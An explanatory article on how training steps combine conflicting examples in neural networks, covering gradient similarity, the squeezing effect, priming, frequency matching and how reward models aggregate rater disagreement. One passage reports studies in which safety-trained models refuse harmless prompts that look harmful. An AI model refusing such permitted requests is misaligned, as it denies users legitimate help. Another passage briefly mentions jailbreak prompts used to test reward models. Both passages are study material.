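# How neural networks combine conflicting training examples and respond to single counterexamples

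## What a training step does, and what counts as a correction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the answers in the examples, and changes the weights a little to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and they get most of their abilities from training on text.

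Training examples often conflict. One page gives a date that another page contradicts, or a pattern holds in a thousand sentences and fails in the next. Developers also train finished models further to fix particular mistakes. In both cases, the network is trained on an example that conflicts with what it has learned so far, and how it changes depends on how a single training step works.

### From weights to probabilities

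Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe a network as layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers to the output without changing the weights.

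At the end of the pass, a language model has one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where z_i is the score of token *i* (Ren, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*).

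The example from here on is rails, a family of mostly ground-living birds. Many species fly, but some that live only on islands do not. Suppose a model has learned that every rail flies, in the sense that it answers "yes" whichever rail it is asked about, not that it has stored the rule as a sentence. For the weka, a flightless rail from New Zealand, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05.

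### Loss, gradient and step

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a training example. Language models mostly use cross-entropy loss, which for an example with one correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. The model gives the correct answer for the weka a probability of 0.05, so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. For the water rail, a European and Asian species that can fly, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05.

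The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Taken together the slopes give the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. The learning rate sets how far. In symbols:

w ← w − η × (average gradient)

Here *w* is the whole set of weights and η (eta) is the learning rate, usually a small number. The average runs over a batch, the group of examples used for one step. Computing the gradient over the entire training collection before each step would take too much computation, so the program draws a small random batch, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Ren notes that a single step is noisy and may even raise the total loss. Because the gradients are averaged, a lone counterexample in a batch of 1,000 contributes one thousandth of its own gradient to the step.

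How hard an example pushes depends on the residual, the difference between the probability the model gives an answer and the target probability. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each output score equals this difference. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for both birds, but the target is 0 for the weka and 1 for the water rail, so the residuals are 0.95 and −0.05. At the output scores, the surprising weka example therefore pushes nineteen times as hard as one confirming example. The effect on weights further back depends on the rest of the network.

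Stein and Raidl point out a feedback loop in training. The slope for any one weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and changing that weight alters the others' slopes at the next step. The same sentence about the weka can therefore produce a different change early in training than late, or after a different sequence of examples.

Most of the discussion so far fits plain gradient descent, but many developers use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) still describes it as widely used. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves that ratio unchanged, so the length of a weight's step depends much more on how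 consistently its recent gradients pointed one way than on how large they were.

### Kinds of training, and reading a correction

A language model goes through such steps in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in large amounts of ordinary text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" could all come next. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports this order. One form of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the cross-entropy loss and trains on fixed example answers. Another, on-policy reinforcement learning, has the model write its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

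The supervised and reinforcement learning objectives have similar formulas. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) writes the supervised loss as the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *y* comes from the fixed examples. The reinforcement learning loss is the average of −A(x,y) log π(y|x), with *y* drawn from the model itself. The advantage, *A*, compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same input. When *A* is negative, the training step pushes the answer's probability down.

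Supervised fine-tuning can train the model towards "no" on the weka example however improbable that answer is, but a reinforcement learner has to sample "no" first. If it samples eight answers and each has a 0.95 chance of being "yes", all eight will be "yes" about two times in three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). All eight then earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the example produces no gradient from the reward. Some algorithms also restrain the size of updates. PPO, the algorithm used in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each sampled token, which removes the incentive to move the ratio past a set margin.

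Training can be more or less on-policy, depending on how often the developer samples new answers from the model. The developer can sample once from the starting model and train on those answers throughout, sample again at the start of each pass through the data, or sample at every step. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats only sampling at every step as fully on-policy, and treats sampling at each pass as an approximation to it.

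Telling a model in a conversation that "wekas cannot fly" differs from all of these because it changes the model's input and not its weights. Here, a correction means a change of weights, so this does not count as one. The model may well answer correctly with the sentence in its input, but a new conversation without it starts from the old answer. A product that saves the sentence and inserts it into later conversations also changes only the input. Shenfeld and colleagues call today's models "largely static" once developers have deployed them.

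### Three grades of correction

A counterexample is a training example whose answer, true or false, contradicts what the model has learned to say in such cases. A false sentence saying that the water rail cannot fly would affect this model in the same way as the true sentence about the weka, because the calculation in a training step doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

Suppose the developer now trains the model once on the weka, with "no" as the answer. Three different results could each pass for success:

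- *Local correction*: the answer to the counterexample itself changes. The model now answers "no" for the weka.
- *Rule revision*: the answers change across the whole class of cases that the counterexample bears on. Here that means the other flightless island rails, such as the takahē and the Guam rail, while the water rail keeps its "yes".
- *Lasting correction*: the change survives further training on other data.

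Testing for the second grade, rule revision, requires deciding beforehand which class of birds the revision should cover, because a single example doesn't determine it. One flightless weka is compatible with "island rails do not fly", with "New Zealand birds do not fly" and with "the weka is odd". Here, knowledge of real birds determines the class.

A model with three weights is enough to show that a step can achieve one grade of correction without achieving another. The first weight applies to every rail, the second only to island rails, and the third only to the weka. A bird's score *s* is the sum of the weights that apply to it, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is softmax for two answers. The answer is "yes" when this probability is above one half. One step on the weka lowers all three weights by the learning rate times the residual of 0.95. The table gives the probability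 of "yes" before and after that step for three invented starting points.

| Starting weights (rail, island, weka) | Learning rate | Weka | Takahē | Water rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.95 → 0.39 | 0.95 → 0.67 | 0.95 → 0.86 |
| 2, −1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.82 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

The top row shows only a local correction. The weka's answer flips because it depends on all three lowered weights, while the takahē's depends on only two of them and stays at "yes". Four further steps on the true example "the water rail flies", at the same learning rate, undo the correction by raising the rail weight enough to bring the weka back to 0.53.

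In the middle row, the step changes the rule but not the model's answer on the counterexample. This model started with a high weight for the weka alone, as it might after reading many times that wekas fly, and with some doubt about island rails in general. The step moves the takahē and any other island rail to "no", while the weka stays at "yes". A developer who tested only the trained question would conclude that nothing had happened. The change may not last, since seven steps on the water rail put the takahē back at 0.52.

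The bottom row shows persistence alone, the weakest of the three cases. At this low learning rate no answer changes, and the probability of "no" for the weka rises only from 4.7 to 6.2 percent. If later training never changes these three weights, that shift is permanent and in the right direction, but of little use to anyone asking about wekas. A claim that a correction lasted is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the new answer for the weka lasted or the new answers for island rails did.

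### Why a network has nothing to strike out

Correcting a database is much simpler. If a table has "flies: yes" in the weka's row, a clerk changes the entry to "no". This kind of correction is never a rule revision. It is always local, because the takahē's row doesn't change, and lasting, because the new entry stays until somebody edits it.

A rule in logic differs again, because a single counterexample refutes it. "All rails fly" and "the weka is a rail that does not fly" cannot both be true, so anyone who accepts the second must reject the first, however many flying rails they have seen. Logic does not supply a replacement rule, so rejecting the old one leaves open whether the takahē, another rail, can fly.

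A trained network has no database row or written rule to edit. OpenAI describes learning as slight adjustments to the values of a model's weights, and also claims that its models keep no copies of their training data. This is the company's own account, and it does not settle whether a set of weights can reproduce a passage that appeared often in training. But even a fact that the network reproduces perfectly has no separate entry that a developer could overwrite. A counterexample can only shift probabilities, by changing weights that the network already uses for other things.

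The three-weight model understates this because its weights are labelled, whereas no weight in a real network is marked "rail". The network's answer about the weka depends on weights that also contribute to answers about the water rail, about New Zealand, and about how an English sentence ends. A training step that lowers the loss on the weka may therefore change any of those answers, for better or worse. One can estimate the size of each change from the gradients of the two examples involved.

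## How training on one example changes the answers to others

A training step on the weka changes weights that the model also uses for other birds. How much another answer changes depends on how wrong the model was about the weka, how much the two answers rely on the same weights, and how much room the other answer's probability has to change. Ren, Danica Sutherland and colleagues combined these three quantities in one formula.

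### The formula, step by step

Let *x* be the training example, *y* its correct answer, and *x'* any other input whose answer one wants to follow.

The calculation starts from the list of residuals on *x*, which Ren writes as G(x,y). For the weka, the residuals are 0.95 for "yes" and −0.95 for "no".

Let J(x) be a table with a row for each score and a column for each weight, where each entry is the rate at which that score on *x* changes as that weight changes slightly. A step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η J(x)ᵀ G(x,y), where G(x,y) contains the residuals and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. A weight changes more if the scores on *x* depend strongly on it.

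The new weights change the scores on *x'* by −η J(x') J(x)ᵀ G(x,y), where J(x') is the table of slopes for *x'*. The product J(x') J(x)ᵀ is the gradient similarity of the two inputs, K(x',x), also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's slope on *x'* times its slope on *x*, so a weight contributes only if the scores on both inputs depend on it.

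What remains is the conversion from scores to probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, no probability changes. The last factor, A(x'), therefore subtracts from each score's change the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. The result is the change in the log-probabilities of the answers to *x'*:

Δ log p(x') ≈ −η A(x') K(x',x) G(x,y)

The calculation is approximate (≈) because it treats all slopes as constant during the step, which is nearly true if the step is small. This is a first-order approximation.

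In the three-weight model of the rails, K counts the weights that two birds have in common. The weka shares three with itself, two with the takahē and one with the water rail, so a training step on the weka moves the takahē's score two thirds as far as the weka's own and the water rail's one third as far. In a real network, K sums over millions or billions of weights and can be negative. When K is negative, training on one example lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer to the other. Ren describes such pairs as contradictory.

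Two examples can influence each other unequally, even though their similarity is the same in both directions, because G depends on the example being trained on and A on the example being observed. A training step on a badly wrong answer can noticeably shift a nearby correct one, but a step on the correct answer has almost no effect on the wrong one because its residual is tiny.

### Why a confident error moves slowly

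With only two possible answers, the matrices reduce to single numbers. The log-odds of the new answer, ln(p/(1−p)), are zero when its probability p is one half and negative when p is lower. One training step raises the log-odds by the learning rate times K times the residual.

Suppose a model is more confident than the one above and gives "no" a probability of only 0.01 for the weka. The residual is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so the push from cross-entropy loss is almost as strong as it can be. If the learning rate times the weka's similarity to itself is 0.5, the log-odds of "no" rise by 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50, from −4.60 to −4.10. This raises the probability of "no" to only about 0.016, so the model still answers "yes" more than 98 times in 100.

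A neighbour with 0.3 times that similarity moves 0.3 times as far, or about 0.15. The table shows how two such neighbours move, assuming the similarities stay constant and the model trains only on the weka.

| Bird | Similarity, relative to the weka's own | "No" before | After 1 step | After 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weka | 1 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.51 |
| Takahē, equally confident error | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
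| Guam rail, model undecided | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The model's probability for the weka takes eleven training steps to rise above one half. The probability for the takahē, which started at the same value, is then still 0.04, so the correction is local. The Guam rail's answer flips after a single step on a different bird because its probability was already near one half. Whether an answer flips therefore depends on its initial probability as well as on similarity to the training example.

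When the model is more confident in its error, each step changes the log-odds only slightly more. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the residual is 0.9999 instead of 0.99, about one percent larger, but the log-odds start at −9.2, twice as far from the boundary. The model would then need about nine more steps on the weka example to reach the boundary. The updates shrink once the model has learned the answer. When "no" has reached a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01 and the next step adds only 0.005 to the log-odds.

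### Similarity in trained networks

Ren tested the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, with a large learning rate to make the effect visible, the network gave the answer "4" more probability for that image and also for an image of a 9. Its output for an image of a 0 barely changed. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so in this case the similarity of gradients matched how similar the digits look to people.

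Such agreement can do harm when two inputs look alike but need different answers. Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests often also refuse harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals as answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then rejected more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected more than 75 percent. But the models also rejected over 20 percent of harmless prompts that looked harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10 percent early in training even for ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

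The same team estimated K between 25 harmful, 25 harmful-looking and 25 ordinary prompts throughout the safety training. Between harmful and harmful-looking prompts, K was high from the start and stayed roughly stable, so learning to refuse one kind kept making the models more likely to refuse the other. This correlation could have another cause, but Lu and colleagues also added a stage before the safety training that pushed apart the model's internal activity for the two kinds of prompt. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this lowers an upper limit on K. Models given this extra stage refused fewer harmless prompts. One of the five benchmarks, XSTest, is not an independent test, because it supplied the harmful-looking prompts for the extra stage. The extra stage also changes more in the model than K.

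### Neighbours first, own label later

In ordinary training, a network learns each example alongside others. Ren studied what happens to examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, using a small network with four fully connected layers and artificial data with three classes, for which one can calculate the true probability of each class. For easy examples, the network's prediction went straight to the label. For hard examples, whose labels were improbable given the input, the prediction first moved towards the true probabilities and later turned towards the label. Ren calls this a zig-zag path. Mislabelled images, such as a horse labelled "plane", are hard examples.

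Early in training, the network's predictions are all uncertain, so the residuals are of similar size, and the many similar examples with ordinary labels together affect the prediction for the odd example more than its own label does. As the network learns the ordinary examples, their residuals shrink and they stop affecting that prediction. The odd example still has a large residual, so its own label now determines which way the prediction moves.

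A model of just ten rails can reproduce this rise and fall. Each bird's score is the sum of one weight shared by all ten and one weight of its own, and all the weights start at zero. Nine birds are labeled "flies" and the weka is labeled "does not fly". Each step averages the gradients of all ten examples, with a learning rate of 1. Over the first eight steps, the predicted probability that the weka flies rises from 0.50 to 0.72, even though every step includes the weka's own label. The probability then falls, dropping below one half at the thirty-fourth step, when it is 0.93 for each of the other nine birds.

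When training stops therefore matters. On 5,000 of the artificial examples, Ren found that most predictions were close to the true probabilities at the early stopping point, but by the end of training the network had nearly memorised the labels. ResNet18, a larger image network, showed a noisier version of the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The gradients don't reveal whether an odd label is a mistake or a true counterexample. Stopping early protects the model if the label is a mistake, and some methods for noisy data rely on this, but it leaves the model with the neighbours' wrong answer if the label is a true counterexample, like the weka's.

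*Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Patterson, 1996) describes this contest in networks that learn to read words aloud. The support for a word's correct pronunciation is expressed as the word's own frequency, plus the frequencies of its "friends" (similarly spelled words with a matching pronunciation), minus the frequencies of its "enemies" (similarly spelled words with a conflicting pronunciation). Each friend and enemy counts in proportion to its similarity to the word.

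The enemies of "pint" include "mint" and "hint". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "pint" occurs 10 times in the training data and has five enemies that occur 8 times each, all with a similarity of 0.5. The sum is 10 − 20 = −10, so the network would rhyme "pint" with "mint". If "pint" occurred 25 times, the sum would be +5 and the network would pronounce it correctly. This agrees with the fact that irregular words can stay irregular when they are common. "Have" keeps its irregular pronunciation despite "gave" and "save" because people use it so often.

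Similarity corresponds to K in this sum, and a word's frequency determines how often training on it affects the other words. This form of the sum omits the residual, which is the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. With cross-entropy loss, the residuals for "mint" and "hint" shrink once the network reads them correctly, so these enemies of "pint" interfere with it less. A rare word like "pint" therefore has a better chance of being learned late in training than its frequency alone would predict.

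### Pushing an answer down

So far every example has supplied a correct answer, but reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of poorly rewarded answers. When a question has only two possible answers, lowering the probability of "yes" is the same as raising the probability of "no". When there are more, the probability taken from the rejected answer moves to one or more of the others.

Ren worked out where the probability taken from a rejected answer goes, using a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer. Reversing the training step for the rejected answer lowers its score and raises each other answer's score in proportion to that other answer's current probability. Because an answer's probability depends on all the scores, most answers can lose probability even though their own scores rise slightly. The rejected answer always loses probability, and the most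 likely of the remaining answers always gains it. Ren calls this the squeezing effect.

In this example, a model is asked which group of birds the weka belongs to and favours "kiwi", although the correct answer is "rail". The table shows the probabilities after a single step on each of four training signals, with the learning rate times the self-similarity set to 1.

| Training signal | "Kiwi" | "Duck" | "Rail" | "Parrot" |
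|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Not "kiwi" | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Not "duck" | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Not "parrot" | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Rail" is correct | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Rejecting "kiwi" mostly shifts probability to "duck", the runner-up, which is also wrong. Rejecting "duck" makes the model more confident in "kiwi" and lowers the correct answer's probability by a third. Even rejecting "parrot", which had a probability of only 0.03, raises "kiwi" by 0.11. Ren found that, in general, the less likely the rejected answer already is, the more probability the other unlikely answers lose. Only the last signal teaches the model that the weka is a rail.

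The effect also appears in full language models. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and widens the gap in probability between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected. Ren ran it on open models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. The gap widened as intended, but after prolonged training the probability of even the preferred answer fell, along with that of the rejected one. The probability had moved to the token that was already most likely at each position, and these tokens did not necessarily form a sensible sentence.

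One step of the simplified calculation cannot account for this, because pushing one answer up and another down with equal force on the same input cancels the squeezing. Ren points out that two answers share the same preceding text only until they first differ. After that, the model computes its scores from different text, so the cancellation weakens and the squeezing builds up over many tokens and steps. In a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary, equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made the probabilities more concentrated, while upward pushes alone spread them out.

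If unlikely rejected answers do the most harm, weakening the push on them should help. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that takes images and text. Its method weakens the push on a rejected answer as the answer's probability under the model falls. The model scored 74.6 percent on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1 percent with ordinary DPO. The method also changes the supervised training beforehand, but the paper reports that the weaker push accounts for most of the gain. On-policy training has a similar advantage, because a model seldom samples answers to which it assigns very low probability.

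### When a new word turns up in the wrong place

Training on the right answer avoids the squeezing effect, but it can also make that answer more likely on questions where it doesn't belong. In the supervised stage of the same experiments, Ren fine-tuned the language models on 5,000 questions with their answers and measured how the probabilities of other responses changed. Paraphrases of a correct answer became more likely at first, then less likely as the model came to favor the exact wording. Strings of random words became less likely throughout. The answer to a different training question became more likely throughout, although it made no sense as a reply. This happened partly because it resembled the right answer, and partly because the model was also learning it for its own question. Ren suggests this may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase outside its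 proper context.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured such leaks one text at a time in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. Their dataset has 1,320 short texts, most of them written by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of twelve keywords from four themes: colours (such as "vermilion"), places ("Tajikistan"), jobs ("electrician") and foods ("haggis"). Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words.

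The researchers started a separate training run for each text. In each run, the model trained on either instructions with answers or Wikipedia articles, in batches of eight examples. The text replaced one of the eight examples in 20 consecutive batches of instructions, or in 40 of Wikipedia articles. The researchers used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00005. The text made up one eighth of each of these batches, a far larger share than a single web page gets in pretraining, so the experiment resembles a deliberate correction more than ordinary learning.

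One of the texts states that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water, replacing answers to which it had assigned high probability. Sun and colleagues call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over sentence openings that were unrelated to the text but shared its theme. With openings from other themes, such as countries or jobs for a text about a colour, priming was much weaker but still present.

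A ratio can exaggerate a leak, since a keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundred times as likely but still almost never appears. The researchers therefore also had the model write continuations, and the keyword did appear more often in them.

The researchers then looked for a property of a text that would predict, before training, how much its keyword would leak into other answers, an effect called priming. They tested eight candidates, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text before training. Training on the text caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The relationship held for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2B and Llama-7B.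 Rewriting the texts to make the keyword more predictable reduced priming, which suggests that the keyword's low probability is a cause of the effect.

In the smaller PaLM 2 model, the link between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations of a text, even though the researchers presented it only once every 20 batches, with ordinary training in between. Installing a new belief may take more presentations, since it requires more than a measurable effect on other answers. When two texts on different themes were inserted during the same run, each affected other answers about as much as it would have alone.

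The residual alone cannot explain the threshold. It is 0.999 for a keyword with a probability of 0.001 and 0.99999 for one with a probability of 0.00001, so a single training step pushes both up almost equally hard. The difference is larger over many steps. Training must raise a keyword's log-odds by 13.7 to take its probability from 0.00001 to 0.9, but by only 4.4 if it starts at 0.1. If every neighbour moves by a fixed fraction of that distance, the rarer keyword should leak about three times as far on the log-odds scale.

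Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing how fast the models memorised a text with how fast the priming grew during the first five steps. The two rose together in PaLM 2, as the idea predicts, but not in Llama-7B or Gemma-2B. A fixed similarity between the text and the test sentences is therefore not enough to explain the results in all three models, and the researchers write that they do not know the mechanism. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was placed in the model's input without training on it, so the effect comes mainly from changes to the weights.

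### Where the formula fails

The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it can be far off for large steps. In the first invented case of the three-weight model, one large step raised the probability of "no" for the weka from 0.05 to 0.61. The formula predicts 1.24 for the same step, which is impossible for a probability. The formula is exact in this model when applied to the log-odds instead, because each score is a plain sum of weights. In a real network, it is only approximate because scores are not plain sums and a large step changes the slopes.

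Using the formula over many steps also requires K to be somewhat stable. Ren assumes only that the ranking of inputs by how much an example affects them stays similar. On the handwritten digits, this held for most of training, even though the size of K changed a good deal. The first 30 or so passes through the data were irregular. A network early in pretraining may therefore spread a correction differently from a finished one.

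The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a weight with small but consistent gradients can contribute more than it does in K. The priming experiments used Adam, which is another reason not to expect the simple formula to fit their results exactly.

The formula is also harder to apply to language models, because an answer usually has many tokens and every pair of positions in the two answers needs its own K. The formula assumes that each token follows the text in the dataset, but a model in use continues from its own output, where one changed word early on can alter everything after it. For a model with seven billion weights, even one full K is too large to compute directly. Lu and colleagues had to approximate it and examined only the first token of each reply, reasoning that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

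Finally, the formula describes the effect of a single training example, whereas a real training step averages the gradients of a whole batch, which may include examples with opposite answers.

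## How contradictory examples add up, and which side wins

If training data contains both answers to a question about the weka, the two answers produce gradients that point in opposite directions, and training averages them. In the simplest case, the question is always worded the same way and appears *n* times with the old answer "yes" and *m* times with the new answer "no".

### Where two answers balance

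Let *p* be the probability the model gives "no". Each "yes" example pushes the score of "no" down with a force equal to its residual, *p*. Each "no" example pushes the same score up with a force of 1 − *p*. Over the whole data set, the pushes cancel when

n × p = m × (1 − p), or p = m/(n + m)

Cross-entropy training therefore settles where the model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the examples. This is called frequency matching, and it also holds with more than two answers.

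With 99 "yes" examples and one "no", the two sides balance when the predicted probability of "no" is *p* = 0.01. At that point, the "no" example has a residual of 0.99 and each "yes" example has a residual of 0.01. The "no" example pushes 99 times as hard as any single "yes" example, but the 99 "yes" examples together cancel it. A surprising example has a large effect at first because its residual is large, but the final prediction reflects only its share of the data.

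If a developer adds nine more counterexamples, "no" is the answer in 10 of 109 examples and *p* rises to about 9 percent. A program that always picks the most likely answer still prints "yes" every time, while one that samples answers according to their probabilities prints "no" about one time in eleven. The most likely answer becomes "no" only with the hundredth counterexample. The log-odds at the balance are ln(m/n), so going from one counterexample to ten changes them as much as going from ten to a hundred.

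This calculation assumes that the model can set the score for this question freely, that old and new examples are mixed together, and that training continues until the pushes cancel. The starting point then makes no difference. If all ten counterexamples came in a row at the end of training, the model could temporarily give "no" a probability much higher than 9 percent.

The result of conflicting examples depends on the loss. Suppose half the texts about a lighthouse say it opened in 1840 and half say 1860. A network that outputs the year as a single number usually trains on squared error, (z − y)², where *z* is its output and *y* is the year in the text. The slope is 2(z − y), and the slopes add up to zero when *z* is the mean of the years, so the network answers 1850, which no text gives. A language model trained with cross-entropy gives 1840 and 1860 a probability of one half each.

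### When raters disagree

Human raters also produce conflicting labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*: 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where *r* is the score.

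Raters may disagree for reasons the data do not record, such as their incomes or the instructions they followed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these reasons hidden context and prove that, when it is present, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

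Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that again rests on a balance of residuals. The residual of a comparison is the predicted share of raters who prefer the answer minus the actual share. Training stops changing an answer's score when its residuals against all rivals sum to zero, so that its average predicted share equals its Borda count. Since a higher score always raises the average predicted share, the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Only the averages have to match, so the model can still be wrong about a particular pair.

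An invented example shows how wrong this can be. Raters compare a short answer, a detailed answer and a clumsy paraphrase of the detailed one. Sixty percent of the raters rank the short answer first, and the other forty percent rank it last. All of them prefer the detailed answer to the paraphrase.

| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to clumsy | Borda count | Fitted score |
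|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Detailed | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 | −1.55 |

The detailed answer gets the highest score, although 60 percent of the raters prefer the short one to any other. From these scores, the reward model predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one. Without the clumsy paraphrase, the short answer would have won by 60 to 40, so adding one candidate reverses the result even though no rater changes their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, because the answers sampled for comparison often include several paraphrases of the same one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists the failure to follow majorities as a known weakness that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

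Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model, a step that looks like cleaning up noisy labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example, the short answer wins both of its contests, so the change moves it into first place.

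Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose one point of benefit from the extra text, while the other 20 percent gain twenty points. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the information is worth giving. A network trained with squared error on users' ratings of the benefit would learn this average, but a reward model trained on comparisons learns to leave the grant out because most users prefer other content.

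Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit if the variation between raters is random and has the same distribution for every answer. Careless raters therefore do less harm than raters who want different things.

The team also tested reward models on a public data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The data didn't tell the reward model which criterion applied. The team then had the models score safe and harmful answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of the prompts, and one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4 percent. A model trained on both fell in between, at 25.1 percent.

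The later reinforcement learning can enlarge a small difference in score. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the example above, with β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the detailed answer ends up 21 times as likely as the short one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that as the restraint weakens, all the probability goes to the Borda winner. Reinforcement learning can almost entirely remove the minority's answer, whereas supervised training on answers written by the same raters would keep it at its share of the data.

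### Different questions that share weights

Examples can also conflict when their inputs are different. A photograph of a plane and a photograph of a bird have different correct labels, but both may show a lot of blue sky. If the network uses the sky to recognise planes, the gradient similarity of the two examples is negative, so a training step on the plane photograph makes the network's answer for the bird worse.

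In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for such conflicts by tracking the loss on each training image. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. At chosen training steps, they picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most and sorted them by eye. The images fell into pairs of opposing groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. One pair was planes and other objects against the sky, and another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

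Early in training, the network had not yet learned to tell a bird's shape from a plane's, so the fastest way to lower the loss was to give "plane" roughly the probability it has among pictures with sky. This is frequency matching again, applied to a feature instead of a question. The network then learned useful features such as shape, but training also made it more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Steps of the usual length began to overshoot the balance, making "plane" alternately more and less likely for every picture with sky, and the swings grew. The loss on each group alternated between high and low until the total loss also jumped. After that, the network either relied less on the sky or moved to a different region of weight space.

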